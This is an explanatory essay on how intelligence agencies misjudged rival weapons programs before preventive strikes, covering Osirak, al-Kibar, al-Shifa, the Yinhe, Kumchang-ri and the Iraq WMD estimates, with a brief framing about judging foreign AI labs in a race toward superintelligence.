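# Intelligence failures and false alarms in preventive strikes on weapons programs, and what they imply for judging foreign AI labs

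## What does it mean to misjudge a rival's weapons program?

In a preventive strike, a state attacks to stop a threat that may mature only later. Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor Osirak in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007. The United States led an invasion of Iraq in 2003 over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a second air campaign in February 2026. Each time, a government acted on beliefs about what another government was building and why. Intelligence agencies supplied much of the evidence for those beliefs, some of which were wrong.

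A preemptive strike, by contrast, aims at an enemy who seems about to attack. Governments often call their preventive attacks preemptive because preemption is easier to justify under international law, but the two rest on different evidence. A government considering preemption looks at preparations already under way, such as fuelled bombers or troops at the border, and if it holds its fire it will usually find out within days whether it read them correctly. A government considering a preventive strike has to forecast events years ahead, including decisions that the rival's leaders have not yet made. If it strikes, it may never learn whether the forecast was right, because the strike changes the events it was forecasting.

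### From uranium to a bomb

*Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, divides the work of building a nuclear weapon into three stages: making the fissile material, turning it into a weapon, and pairing the weapon with an aircraft, missile or other means of delivery. Fissile material has atoms that split readily enough to sustain a chain reaction, and there are two main ways to make it.

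One route is enrichment. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the fissile isotope uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Gas centrifuges spin a uranium gas at high speed to separate the two. Power reactors typically run on uranium with less than 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons use about 90 percent, but most of the separation happens at the lower levels. To enrich 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, to 4 percent, a plant must remove about 825 of the other atoms. Reaching 20 percent means removing another 140, and reaching 90 percent only about 27 more. (A real plant also loses some uranium-235 along the way.) Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson, in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), put the effort of reaching 20 percent at about nine tenths of the effort of reaching weapons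 grade. So a country with a large stock of reactor fuel has already done much of the enrichment work for a bomb, whatever it wanted the fuel for.

The other route to a bomb is plutonium. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel turns into plutonium-239, which a reprocessing plant can separate chemically from the spent fuel. A research reactor like Osirak could therefore look like the start of a weapons program.

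The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that a bomb can require less, and the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. Two analysts can therefore differ by a factor of two on how much plutonium is enough for a bomb, even before they estimate how much a rival has.

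Weaponization means turning fissile material into a working device. It requires explosives to drive the material together, electronics to fire the explosives, and a source of neutrons to start the reaction. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that a competent designer could be confident in a simple fission weapon without a nuclear test. It also judged that making the material is the hardest stage and, short of a test explosion, the most visible. Intelligence agencies can therefore most easily see a stage that also has civilian uses, while the weaponization work that would reveal a weapons program is easier to hide.

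### What "a year from a bomb" can mean

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. Newspapers and politicians often treat it as the time needed to build the bomb itself, which can be far longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) collects the official US estimates for Iran. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency put breakout time at "probably less than one week". In 2022 a State Department official estimated that turning the material into a weapon would take about a year, and the top US general said in 2023 that Iran would need "several months" to produce an actual weapon.

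Allies can disagree about how soon a rival could have a weapon partly because they are estimating the time to different things. According to *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, US intelligence estimated before the June 2025 strikes that Iran needed one to two weeks to produce the uranium and at least three months more to build a deliverable weapon. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, estimated 15 days, but for a crude device rather than a weapon Iran could launch.

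Estimates of a rival's timeline also depend on assumptions about how it would build a weapon. When negotiators finished the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's enrichment, US officials estimated that breakout and weaponization would each take a year. They put the total at one year because they assumed that Iran would do both at once. If Iran had done one after the other, the total would have been two years. The breakout estimate also assumed that Iran would use the plants it had declared to inspectors, even though the US government thought it more likely to use secret ones.

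### Four judgments that people run together

People arguing about a rival's weapons program usually mix up four judgments: whether it exists, how far along it is, what its leaders intend, and how much a strike would delay it. A government can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

Whether a weapons program exists depends on how the program is defined. In the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), US agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003. A footnote limits "nuclear weapons program" to weapon design, weaponization and covert uranium work. The definition excluded Iran's declared enrichment, which had resumed in January 2006. Someone who included that enrichment could have accepted every fact in the estimate and still concluded that the program was active.

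The same document shows that the agencies' view of Iran's intentions had changed sharply since May 2005, while their view of the program's maturity had barely changed. In 2005 they had high confidence that Iran was "determined to develop nuclear weapons", but in 2007 they did not know whether it currently intended to. The 2005 assessment said Iran could have enough fissile material by the end of the decade if it sped up, and the 2007 estimate gave late 2009 as the earliest possible date and 2010 to 2015 as the probable one.

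Intention is the hardest of the four to judge from physical evidence. Iran began to breach the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2019, and by June 2020 its breakout time had dropped from about twelve months to between three and six. Davenport and Masterson interpreted this as bargaining over sanctions, since Iran notified the IAEA of its steps in advance and could reverse them. That reading was reasonable, but a state that meant to build a bomb later would want the same centrifuges, so enrichment capacity alone cannot distinguish the two cases. By early 2025 breakout time had fallen to about a week, and US agencies still publicly judged that Iran was not building a weapon. There may also be no settled intention to discover, because leaders can keep the option of a bomb open without having decided whether to build one.

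Analysts forecast how long a strike would delay a weapons program, then estimate the delay again from the damage afterward. After the June 2025 strikes, a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency report put Iran's setback at several months, while Israel's Atomic Energy Commission put it at "many years". Mark Cancian and Chris Park, in CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, attribute much of the confusion to commentators who answered one question and applied the answer to another. Restoring more than a hundred linked sets of centrifuges would take Iran far longer than making a single bomb with whatever centrifuges and enriched uranium survived.

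### Counting the errors

An estimate of maturity or delay can be off by two months or by ten years. A judgment about whether a program exists can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a judgment that a threatening program exists when it does not, and a false negative is a judgment that none exists when one does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency examines 100 countries, 10 of which have a secret weapons program.

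| | Program exists | No program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency raises the alarm | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Agency raises no alarm | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The agency catches 8 of the 10 real programs and correctly clears 72 of the 90 innocent countries, but 18 of its 26 alarms are false. "The false positive rate" could therefore mean 20 percent (18 of the 90 countries without a program) or 69 percent (18 of the 26 alarms), so the rate is of little use here without its denominator. A leader deciding whether to bomb needs the second figure.

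Most of those false alarms result from the low base rate, which is the share of examined countries that have a weapons program, here 10 in 100. The quality of the alarm is its likelihood ratio, or how much more often the agency raises it when the threat is real than when it is not. In the table, that is 80 percent divided by 20 percent, or 4. An alarm multiplies the odds that a country has a program by this ratio, raising them from 1:9 to 4:9. Odds of 4:9 are a 31 percent chance, which matches the 8 true alarms out of 26. If an equally accurate agency examined 100 countries of which 50 had programs, it would raise 40 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 80 percent of its alarms would be right.

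The agency could avoid its two misses by raising the alarm on weaker evidence. Suppose it then catches all 10 programs but also flags 45 of the 90 countries without one. Now 45 of its 55 alarms are false. Changing the alarm threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better sources or analysis can reduce both.

States bomb places they believe to be dangerous, so a list of bombed sites comes almost entirely from the top row of the table. A history based on that list will leave out the programs that everybody missed.

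Agencies seldom give a flat yes or no, so their judgments can also be tested for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. If an agency says "70 percent" on a hundred occasions, about 70 of those events should happen. Calibration is not enough by itself, because an agency that answered "10 percent" for every country in the table would be perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone. The obvious alternative is to count hits, but this rewards analysts for sounding certain, as *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) explains. For example, an analyst might think a dictator has a 60 percent chance of surviving the year. If she simply predicts survival, she can expect 0.6 of a hit. If she instead reports a 60 percent chance that he survives and a 40 percent chance that he doesn't, and her credit is the probability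 she gave to the actual outcome, she can expect only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

### How US agencies state what they believe

The 2007 Iran document was a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a formal judgment agreed among the US intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2008) ranks NIEs as the highest and most formal level of US strategic analysis. The National Intelligence Council manages the process and first circulates the questions the estimate should answer. One or more analysts then write a draft, agency representatives review it line by line, and a board of agency heads approves the result. This normally takes at least several months. Agencies that disagree can record their dissent in the text.

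Estimates carry two kinds of uncertainty. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. Confidence describes how good the basis for the judgment is. High confidence generally means high-quality information or a question that permits a solid answer, and low confidence means fragmentary or doubtful sources. A high-confidence judgment can still give a likelihood well short of certainty, such as a fair coin's 50 percent chance of landing heads.

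The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent and "almost certain" as 95 to 99 percent, with matching ranges for terms below 50 percent. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

Friedman and Zeckhauser counted 19 places in the key judgments of the 2007 Iran estimate where U.S. intelligence agencies used "confidence" to convey how probable something was. The agencies had "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons program, but nobody outside the agencies could tell whether that left a 20 percent or a 60 percent chance that it had. A study by the National Intelligence University, the agencies' own college, which the government released in 2024, found that the agencies used different criteria for confidence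 levels and that most intelligence products seemed to default to "moderate". The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons had used confidence levels without explaining them.

Friedman and Zeckhauser examined 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994 and found that only 16, or 4 percent, expressed any probability numerically, even counting phrases like "close to even". In 200 of the 379, or 53 percent, the agencies considered only one possibility. Checking the calibration of these estimates requires first deciding what probability a phrase like "we believe" stood for.

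### Superintelligence and racing

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and racing means a sustained effort to reach it before rivals do. A government that expected the winner to gain a lasting military advantage might consider sabotaging or bombing a foreign lab. It would then have to judge from outside whether the lab was racing, how close it was to superintelligence, and how long an attack would delay it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether such a race could tempt states into preventive war, though they use a lower threshold of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

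## Were bombed or suspected sites what the attackers thought they were?

A government that suspects a single building has a fair chance of eventually learning the truth about it. Investigators can visit the site, interview people who worked there and compare their findings with the attacker's claims. The record is unusually full for Osirak, the French-built reactor outside Baghdad that Israel bombed in 1981, because Iraqi nuclear scientists published memoirs after Saddam Hussein fell in 2003 and US forces captured many of his government's files.

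### What Israel believed about Osirak

Around the end of 1974, Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. As Dan Reiter recounts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), France refused and instead agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt Osiris-type research reactor and a much smaller companion. An Osiris reactor's core sits in a pool of ordinary water, and scientists use the reactor mainly to test how materials withstand radiation. In normal use, Iraq's reactor would have made almost no plutonium, because the French fuel was 93 percent uranium-235 and so held little of the uranium-238 from which plutonium forms.

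Israel still had good reasons for suspicion. In September 1975 Saddam, then vice president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Between 1978 and 1981 he repeatedly told aides in private that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel, according to Bennett Ramberg's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, published by the Arms Control Association. Italy was supplying Iraq with "hot cells", shielded rooms where technicians can extract plutonium from irradiated uranium. The United States was also worried, and in July 1979 its diplomats told Italy of an "American strong belief" that Iraq was pursuing a nuclear capability, according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*.

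Israeli agents had also obtained the engineering blueprints for the entire reactor, according to Time's *Attack*. In April 1979 saboteurs blew up the reactor core in a French warehouse days before it was due to ship. Time put the resulting delay at two years, though Ramberg counts the operation as a failure.

In October 1980, Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued to his security cabinet for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor. Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin and the head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, were among those who questioned whether Iraq could build a weapon at all. Begin overrode them. His government expected the reactor to start up between July and September 1981 and wanted to strike before then, because bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material. On 7 June 1981, eight F-16s destroyed Osirak in under two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer.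 Israel then claimed that Osirak was a bomb plant, citing "sources of unquestioned reliability", in the wording given by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

### How much plutonium could the reactor have made?

Iraq would have had to rearrange the Osirak reactor to get plutonium from it in quantity. Gruemm, who ran the IAEA's inspections, described the most effective method in *Safeguards and Tamuz* (1981). ("Tamuz" was Iraq's name for the reactors.) The operators would remove the "reflector" elements, put 15 to 20 elements of natural or depleted uranium among the fuel, and surround the core with a blanket of more uranium.

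Analysts differed widely on how much plutonium Iraq could obtain. Reiter collects the Iraqi, French and Israeli estimates, and the CIA made its own in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983). The last column divides the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms by each estimate.

| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, uranium only in the core's empty positions | 1 kg | 8 years |
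| Iraqi scientists, late 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA, with a uranium blanket | up to 10 kg | about 10 months |
| Gruemm, best possible arrangement | 8 to 16 kg | 6 to 12 months |

Israel's estimate of 8 kilograms of plutonium a year was at the bottom of the range that the IAEA's head of inspections calculated for the best arrangement, and below the CIA's figure for a reactor with a blanket. Critics often call it exaggerated, but it was a defensible estimate of what the reactor could physically produce. Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what each analyst assumed Iraq would do to the core. To obtain 8 kilograms, Iraq would have had to rebuild the core, run it that way for a year and extract the plutonium, all without France or the IAEA stopping it.

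### Could Iraq have done it unnoticed?

Under the contract, French technicians, who filed daily reports, would have stayed at the reactor until 1989. The IAEA planned to inspect about every two weeks once more fuel arrived, with automatic cameras running between visits. Reiter cites an estimate that diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool. The operators would also have needed more fuel, which only France supplied. The CIA thought the reactor would probably burn six core loads with a blanket, when the French would expect three or four. Its analysts wrote that they "strongly believe" this would be hard to hide.

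Iraq could also have tried to make a bomb from the fuel itself, but France had delivered only about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, less than half the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. France had also taken a precaution that it hid from Iraq. In July 1980, a French official told US diplomats in Paris that his government was irradiating the fuel before shipping it, which he said made it unusable in weapons, according to a declassified cable reported in *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (Daragahi, 2021). The official probably overstated the protection. Irradiated fuel is dangerous to handle and slower to turn into bomb material, but Iraq included this fuel in a crash program to build a bomb after it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

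Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, told the US Congress that Iraq could beat the inspections. In *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, he complained that Soviet and Hungarian nationals, who had to give advance notice and had limited authority, had carried out every inspection in Iraq since 1976. Gruemm replied that Richter had never been to Iraq and had ignored how visible the changes to the core would be. But Richter's worry had some basis, because Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for months after Iranian aircraft raided the site in September 1980. When the inspectors returned in January 1981, they worked at night in a blackout, partly by flashlight, and found all the fuel.

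Israel also alleged that Iraq had a secret laboratory 40 meters under the reactor, a depth it later corrected to 4 meters. Gruemm said the room was the vault for the machinery that moves the control rods. Thick concrete and steel shielded it from the reactor above, so nobody could have made plutonium there. A second underground room, a long channel for neutron experiments, could have produced some plutonium, but far more slowly than a rebuilt core. US officials asked Israel for specific intelligence about weapons work at the site and, according to Daragahi, got only vague worst-case scenarios.

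The Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman raised a harder objection. He accepted that the inspections worked as long as Iraq respected them, but Iraq could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty at three months' notice and expel everyone. The answer has to depend on fuel, because Iraq could not make its own and France had promised to cut off supplies if Iraq misused the reactor. Imad Khadduri, a physicist in the Iraqi program, later wrote that even if Iraq had expelled the French and the inspectors, the limited fresh fuel would have ended any attempt to build a bomb at the outset. That seems right for the reactor's early years, but it would have been less reassuring if Iraq had built up a stock of fuel or found another supplier.

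### What Iraq did after the raid

In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in the purges of 1979 and 1980. He told Jafar that Iraq would build a weapon in secret. "From today, that's our goal," he said, according to Reiter. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist who interviewed Jafar and other Iraqi scientists, dates the covert program to the same month. She wrote, as quoted in the New Statesman, that it had its own organization and staff, ample funding and a clear mandate from Saddam.

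She describes Iraq's pursuit of a weapon before the raid as "directionless and disorganized". Khadduri similarly told Ynetnews that "we were only dabbling with some calculations" until the attack led to a political order to make the bomb. The program reportedly grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures are uncertain because they come partly from Khidhir Hamza, a defector whom several people who knew the program accused of exaggerating or lying. Hamza is also Reiter's source for the claim that Saddam directly ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon, which would place the decision before the raid.

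Iraq switched from plutonium to enriching uranium, at sites it did not declare. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because leaving would draw attention to what Iraq was doing. IAEA inspectors kept visiting the declared facilities at Tuwaitha, the research center where Osirak had stood. Thome (1992), a former member of the agency's Iraq team, acknowledged that before 1991 the inspectors knew only what they learned there.

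The CIA also missed the covert program. In June 1983, nearly two years after it began, the agency's analysts saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon" program in Iraq. They noticed that Iraq was paying more attention to secrecy and was interested in enriching uranium with lasers, but they expected the laser work to fail. They thought Iraq's best route to a bomb was a new reactor, probably a large one bought abroad. So although they had correctly judged how hard it would be to misuse Osirak, they kept watching for another reactor like it. Israel's false alarm about Osirak had helped cause this failure to detect a real weapons program.

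In August 1981 the State Department's intelligence branch warned that the raid might have increased Iraq's interest in eventually acquiring nuclear weapons.

### Did the raid buy time?

Ford (2004), in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, concludes that the strike gave Israel at least five to ten years free of an Iraqi nuclear threat, though he also thinks it may have strengthened Iraq's desire for a bomb. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak claimed as many as 15 years. Jeremy Tamsett, writing in the *Nonproliferation Review* in 2004, made the most careful case that the strike delayed Iraq. He argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, where it ran into supply and engineering problems it could not solve. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, and Tamsett took this as proof that the raid had worked.

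Reiter disputes nearly every step. Tamsett assumed that Osirak could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, well above even Gruemm's maximum. Reiter argues that France would have stopped supplying fuel once anyone noticed, however much plutonium the reactor could make. The enrichment program was also making progress. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, equipment to make more and plans for 1,000. Jafar estimated that the centrifuges would be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have enough material for one bomb.

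Reiter's best point is that in 1991 Iraqi scientists had still not finished the explosives or the neutron source, both of which they would have needed for either a plutonium or a uranium bomb. So Iraq would probably have had no weapon in 1991 even if Israel had not bombed Osirak, and the absence of one is poor evidence that the raid delayed Iraq's program.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) finds that the attack set off a covert weapons program "that did not previously exist" but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. In a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq never meant Osirak to produce plutonium for a weapons program, but wanted to learn how to run a better-suited reactor later, outside inspection. If so,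 Israel was right that the purchase served a long-term interest in weapons but wrong about this reactor's purpose.

Iraq was not making bombs at Osirak, and it had no organized program to turn the reactor's output into a bomb. After the raid it created a much larger and better-funded effort that inspectors could not see. In *Osirak Revisited*, Lewis (2005) found that the Iraqi scientists all agreed the secret enrichment drive began in the days after the attack. The evidence is weaker on whether Iraq had a weapons program before then, partly because people define "program" differently. Reiter thinks Khadduri overstates when he says the program began only after the raid, since Saddam already wanted a bomb and scientists had considered how to get one. Iraq later gave 1988 as the year it formally decided to build weapons.

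Iraqi memoirs cannot establish what Saddam would have done if Israel had not attacked. He might have grown frustrated with the French and started a secret program anyway, perhaps in the mid-1980s. Reiter concedes this but argues that the raid probably brought the program forward. His conclusion is more plausible than Ford's estimate of five to ten years, because the plutonium route that the raid closed was already so limited. But it depends on judging the intentions of a dictator who had wanted the bomb for years, using the accounts of scientists who had their own reasons to describe their early work as harmless.

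### Al-Kibar: a reactor without a visible weapons program

In 2007 Israel identified an undeclared reactor at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Its intelligence service had obtained photographs from inside the building and showed them to the United States in April. American analysts had seen the plain, boxy building in satellite images but could not tell what it was. The photographs showed the steel lining of a reactor vessel and, on top, a pattern of tube openings like the one at Yongbyon, the North Korean reactor that had made plutonium for that country's bombs. According to the later US account, Syria had started construction in 2001, about six years before anyone identified the site.

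The CIA had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons program. Its analysts had found no reprocessing plant and no sign of work on a warhead. US intelligence officials told reporters in April 2008 that they did believe the reactor was for weapons, because it had no power lines to carry electricity away and was badly suited to research. Their confidence was low because they had little physical evidence for that inference, and this distinction between likelihood and confidence affected a decision about war.

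In his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), President George W. Bush recounts telling Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert that he could not justify bombing a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies stood behind the claim that it had a weapons program. Bush proposed exposing the reactor and demanding that Syria dismantle it. Olmert refused, and Israel destroyed the building on 6 September 2007.

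Syria maintained that the building was an ordinary military site. It cleared the wreckage, buried what was left and put up a new structure. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium, which Syria attributed to Israeli munitions. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, Syria's new leaders gave inspectors more access. In 2025 the agency reported processed uranium at another site that it had linked to al-Kibar.

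Israel was therefore almost certainly right about what it bombed. It remains unproven whether Syria had the rest of a weapons program. A search for a reprocessing plant might have settled that in 2007 if Syria had allowed one. The bombing destroyed much of the evidence, and Syria's clean-up removed more. As far as anyone has found, Syria did not respond by expanding a secret weapons program the way Iraq did after the Osirak strike. Ramberg argues from al-Kibar that bombing can end a nuclear effort when the country lacks the scientists to rebuild. Syria lacked them and had depended on North Korean help.

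### Al-Shifa: a soil sample and a medicine factory

On 20 August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. Al-Qaeda had bombed two US embassies in East Africa thirteen days earlier, and the Clinton administration believed the plant was helping to make VX, a nerve agent, and had ties to Osama bin Laden. The missiles destroyed the factory and killed a night watchman.

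The main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent working for the CIA had collected near the plant in December 1997. A laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, an ingredient in one way of making VX. US officials announced that EMPTA had no commercial use. Some chemists replied that it had possible industrial uses and that a test could confuse it with a related pesticide.

The sample's handling was at least as troubling as its chemistry. The agent took the soil from outside the fence, so even a perfect test could not show that the chemical came from the factory. Outsiders had only the CIA's word for where the soil had come from and who had held it since. In July 1998 CIA analysts recommended getting more soil before drawing firm conclusions, as James Risen reported in the *New York Times* in 1999, but nobody did so before the missile strike. State Department analysts also doubted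 the case against the factory.

Other parts of the case were discredited within days. The plant was one of Sudan's main producers of medicines, though officials had described it as secretive and said it sold none. The United Nations had even approved a contract for it to supply veterinary medicine to Iraq. The administration also did not know that Salah Idris, a Saudi businessman, had bought the factory about five months earlier. The Treasury froze his assets after the strike and released them in 1999 when he sued.

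Idris hired an American chemist, who sampled the ruins and found no EMPTA. That result deserves some caution because Idris was paying for the work and the samples were taken after an explosion, ten months after the CIA's. Sudan asked the UN Security Council to send its own investigators, but the United States opposed the request. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that Clinton and his senior advisers still stood by their judgment, but that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA. The CIA's result was most likely a false positive, though a UN team with access to the site in 1998 could have judged that with far more authority.

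### Two suspicions that inspectors tested

In July 1993 the United States told China that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for mustard gas and nerve agents to Iran. American officials had more than one source and said they were highly certain. China denied the charge. US warships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe* to the Gulf region, where it drifted in international waters for about three weeks because no port would take it. The two governments agreed that Saudi inspectors would search the cargo at the port of Dammam, with Chinese representatives present and American experts advising. The inspectors finished on 4 September, six weeks after the accusation, and found none of the chemicals.

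The search established what was on the ship, though not how the intelligence had gone wrong, and the United States signed a statement accepting the result. China demanded an apology and compensation and got neither. Chinese officials and commentators still cite the *Yinhe* as an example of American bullying, so the episode did diplomatic harm well beyond the delay to the cargo. But nobody died, and the United States found out that it was wrong. Boarding the ship by force or attacking it at sea because of the same mistake would have done much more harm.

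The tunnels at Kumchang-ri, in North Korea, were a harder problem. In August 1998 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence agencies had found a huge underground complex there and suspected that it would hold a reactor or a reprocessing plant. Either would have violated the 1994 agreement under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium program. The suspicion rested heavily on satellite images of digging, but tunnels look much the same from above whatever their purpose. Attacking the site to find out could have started a war. In an earlier crisis General Gary Luck had warned against bombing the country's nuclear facilities: "If we pull an Osirak, they will be coming south."

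North Korea first demanded $300 million for a visit. It agreed to one in March 1999, around the time the United States promised more food aid. American officials denied that the food was payment for the visit, but few observers believed them. A US team inspected the site in May and found a large, empty network of tunnels. In June the State Department announced that the site contained no reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or under construction, and that its layout was poorly suited to either. Inspectors returned a year later and found no change.

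The inspectors could not say what the tunnels were for, and the State Department did not rule out some other nuclear use. Skeptics pointed out that North Korea had had nine months to remove anything incriminating. It could have removed equipment, but it could not easily have changed the tunnels' size and shape, so the finding about their layout mattered more than the finding that they were empty.

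Inspection worked in both cases because the accusation was specific. Saudi inspectors could open containers, and American engineers could measure whether a reactor would fit in a tunnel. At Osirak the IAEA could confirm that Iraq had not diverted any fuel, but Begin feared what Saddam would do years later, which inspectors could not check. Clearing Kumchang-ri also did not rule out secret nuclear work at other North Korean sites. In 2002 the United States accused the country of running a secret uranium enrichment program, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of centrifuges at Yongbyon.

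## Why was Iraq's arsenal underestimated in 1991 and overestimated in 2003?

In November 1990, as American troops gathered to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons program. In October 2002 they again had very little direct evidence of a program, but most of them concluded that Iraq was hiding one. They were wrong both times, and the first mistake helped cause the second.

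### What inspectors found after the Gulf War

The 1991 UN ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its longer-range missiles and its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, together called weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The IAEA searched for the nuclear program, and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched for the rest. Iraq tried to hide the evidence. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying off calutrons, giant electromagnets that separate uranium isotopes by a method the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned. Iraq then admitted to a large enrichment effort. In September inspectors found documents on bomb design and refused to give them back, so Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a Baghdad parking lot for four days.

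The agencies had also underestimated the biological program, by a factor of about thirty. According to *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of the WMD Commission inquiry that Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb led for President Bush, the prewar estimate was up to 1,000 liters of biological agent, but Iraq later admitted making 30,165 liters. Iraq did so only in 1995, after UNSCOM confronted it with evidence of its imports and after Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of his weapons industries, defected.

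Kamel also told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological stocks and that the programs were moribund, but the public heard that he had said the opposite. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Jervis (2010) could not explain who had spread the false version or why analysts paid so little attention to what Kamel had said.

For the rest of the decade, the agencies' estimates of the nuclear program were fairly restrained. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough fissile material for a bomb once it restarted work, but they could not tell whether it had restarted. They lost their best source in 1998, when the inspectors left after Saddam stopped them from working. In December 2000 the agencies still saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps toward restarting the program.

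### The October 2002 estimate and the aluminum tubes

Members of Congress asked for a National Intelligence Estimate in September 2002, during the debate about attacking Iraq. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report, the intelligence agencies had never produced one devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They finished this one within weeks instead of the usual months. In its *Key Judgments* (2002), the agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most thought it was rebuilding its nuclear program and would probably have a bomb within the decade.

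After the March 2003 invasion, a CIA mission called the Iraq Survey Group looked for the weapons. David Kay, its first leader, told Congress in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong", a remark quoted in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*.

The nuclear judgment depended mainly on aluminum tubes. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of them in a high-strength alloy. A CIA analyst who had worked in the enrichment industry quickly concluded they were rotors, the spinning cylinders inside gas centrifuges. His superiors passed this on to policymakers before other agencies had studied the tubes. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which had the government's experts on conventional weapons, supported him by saying the tubes were a poor choice for rockets.

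Analysts could have checked that claim against an 81-millimeter rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, which used tubes of the same alloy and identical dimensions. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, had published the details in August 2001, yet the Army center's two main rocket analysts told the WMD Commission that they had not known the rocket's dimensions. In early September 2002, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA rejected the idea because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

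The Department of Energy thought Iraq could adapt the tubes for centrifuges but probably wanted them for rockets. The tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for use as rotors. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggested that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made from these tubes to produce one bomb a year, and that a prototype it had built before the Gulf War was four to five times as effective. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) agreed about the tubes. It was also the only agency to dissent from the wider judgment that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, finding the evidence "inadequate" to show that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons effort. The Department of Energy accepted the wider judgment because of other purchases, activity at suspect sites and reports about African uranium.

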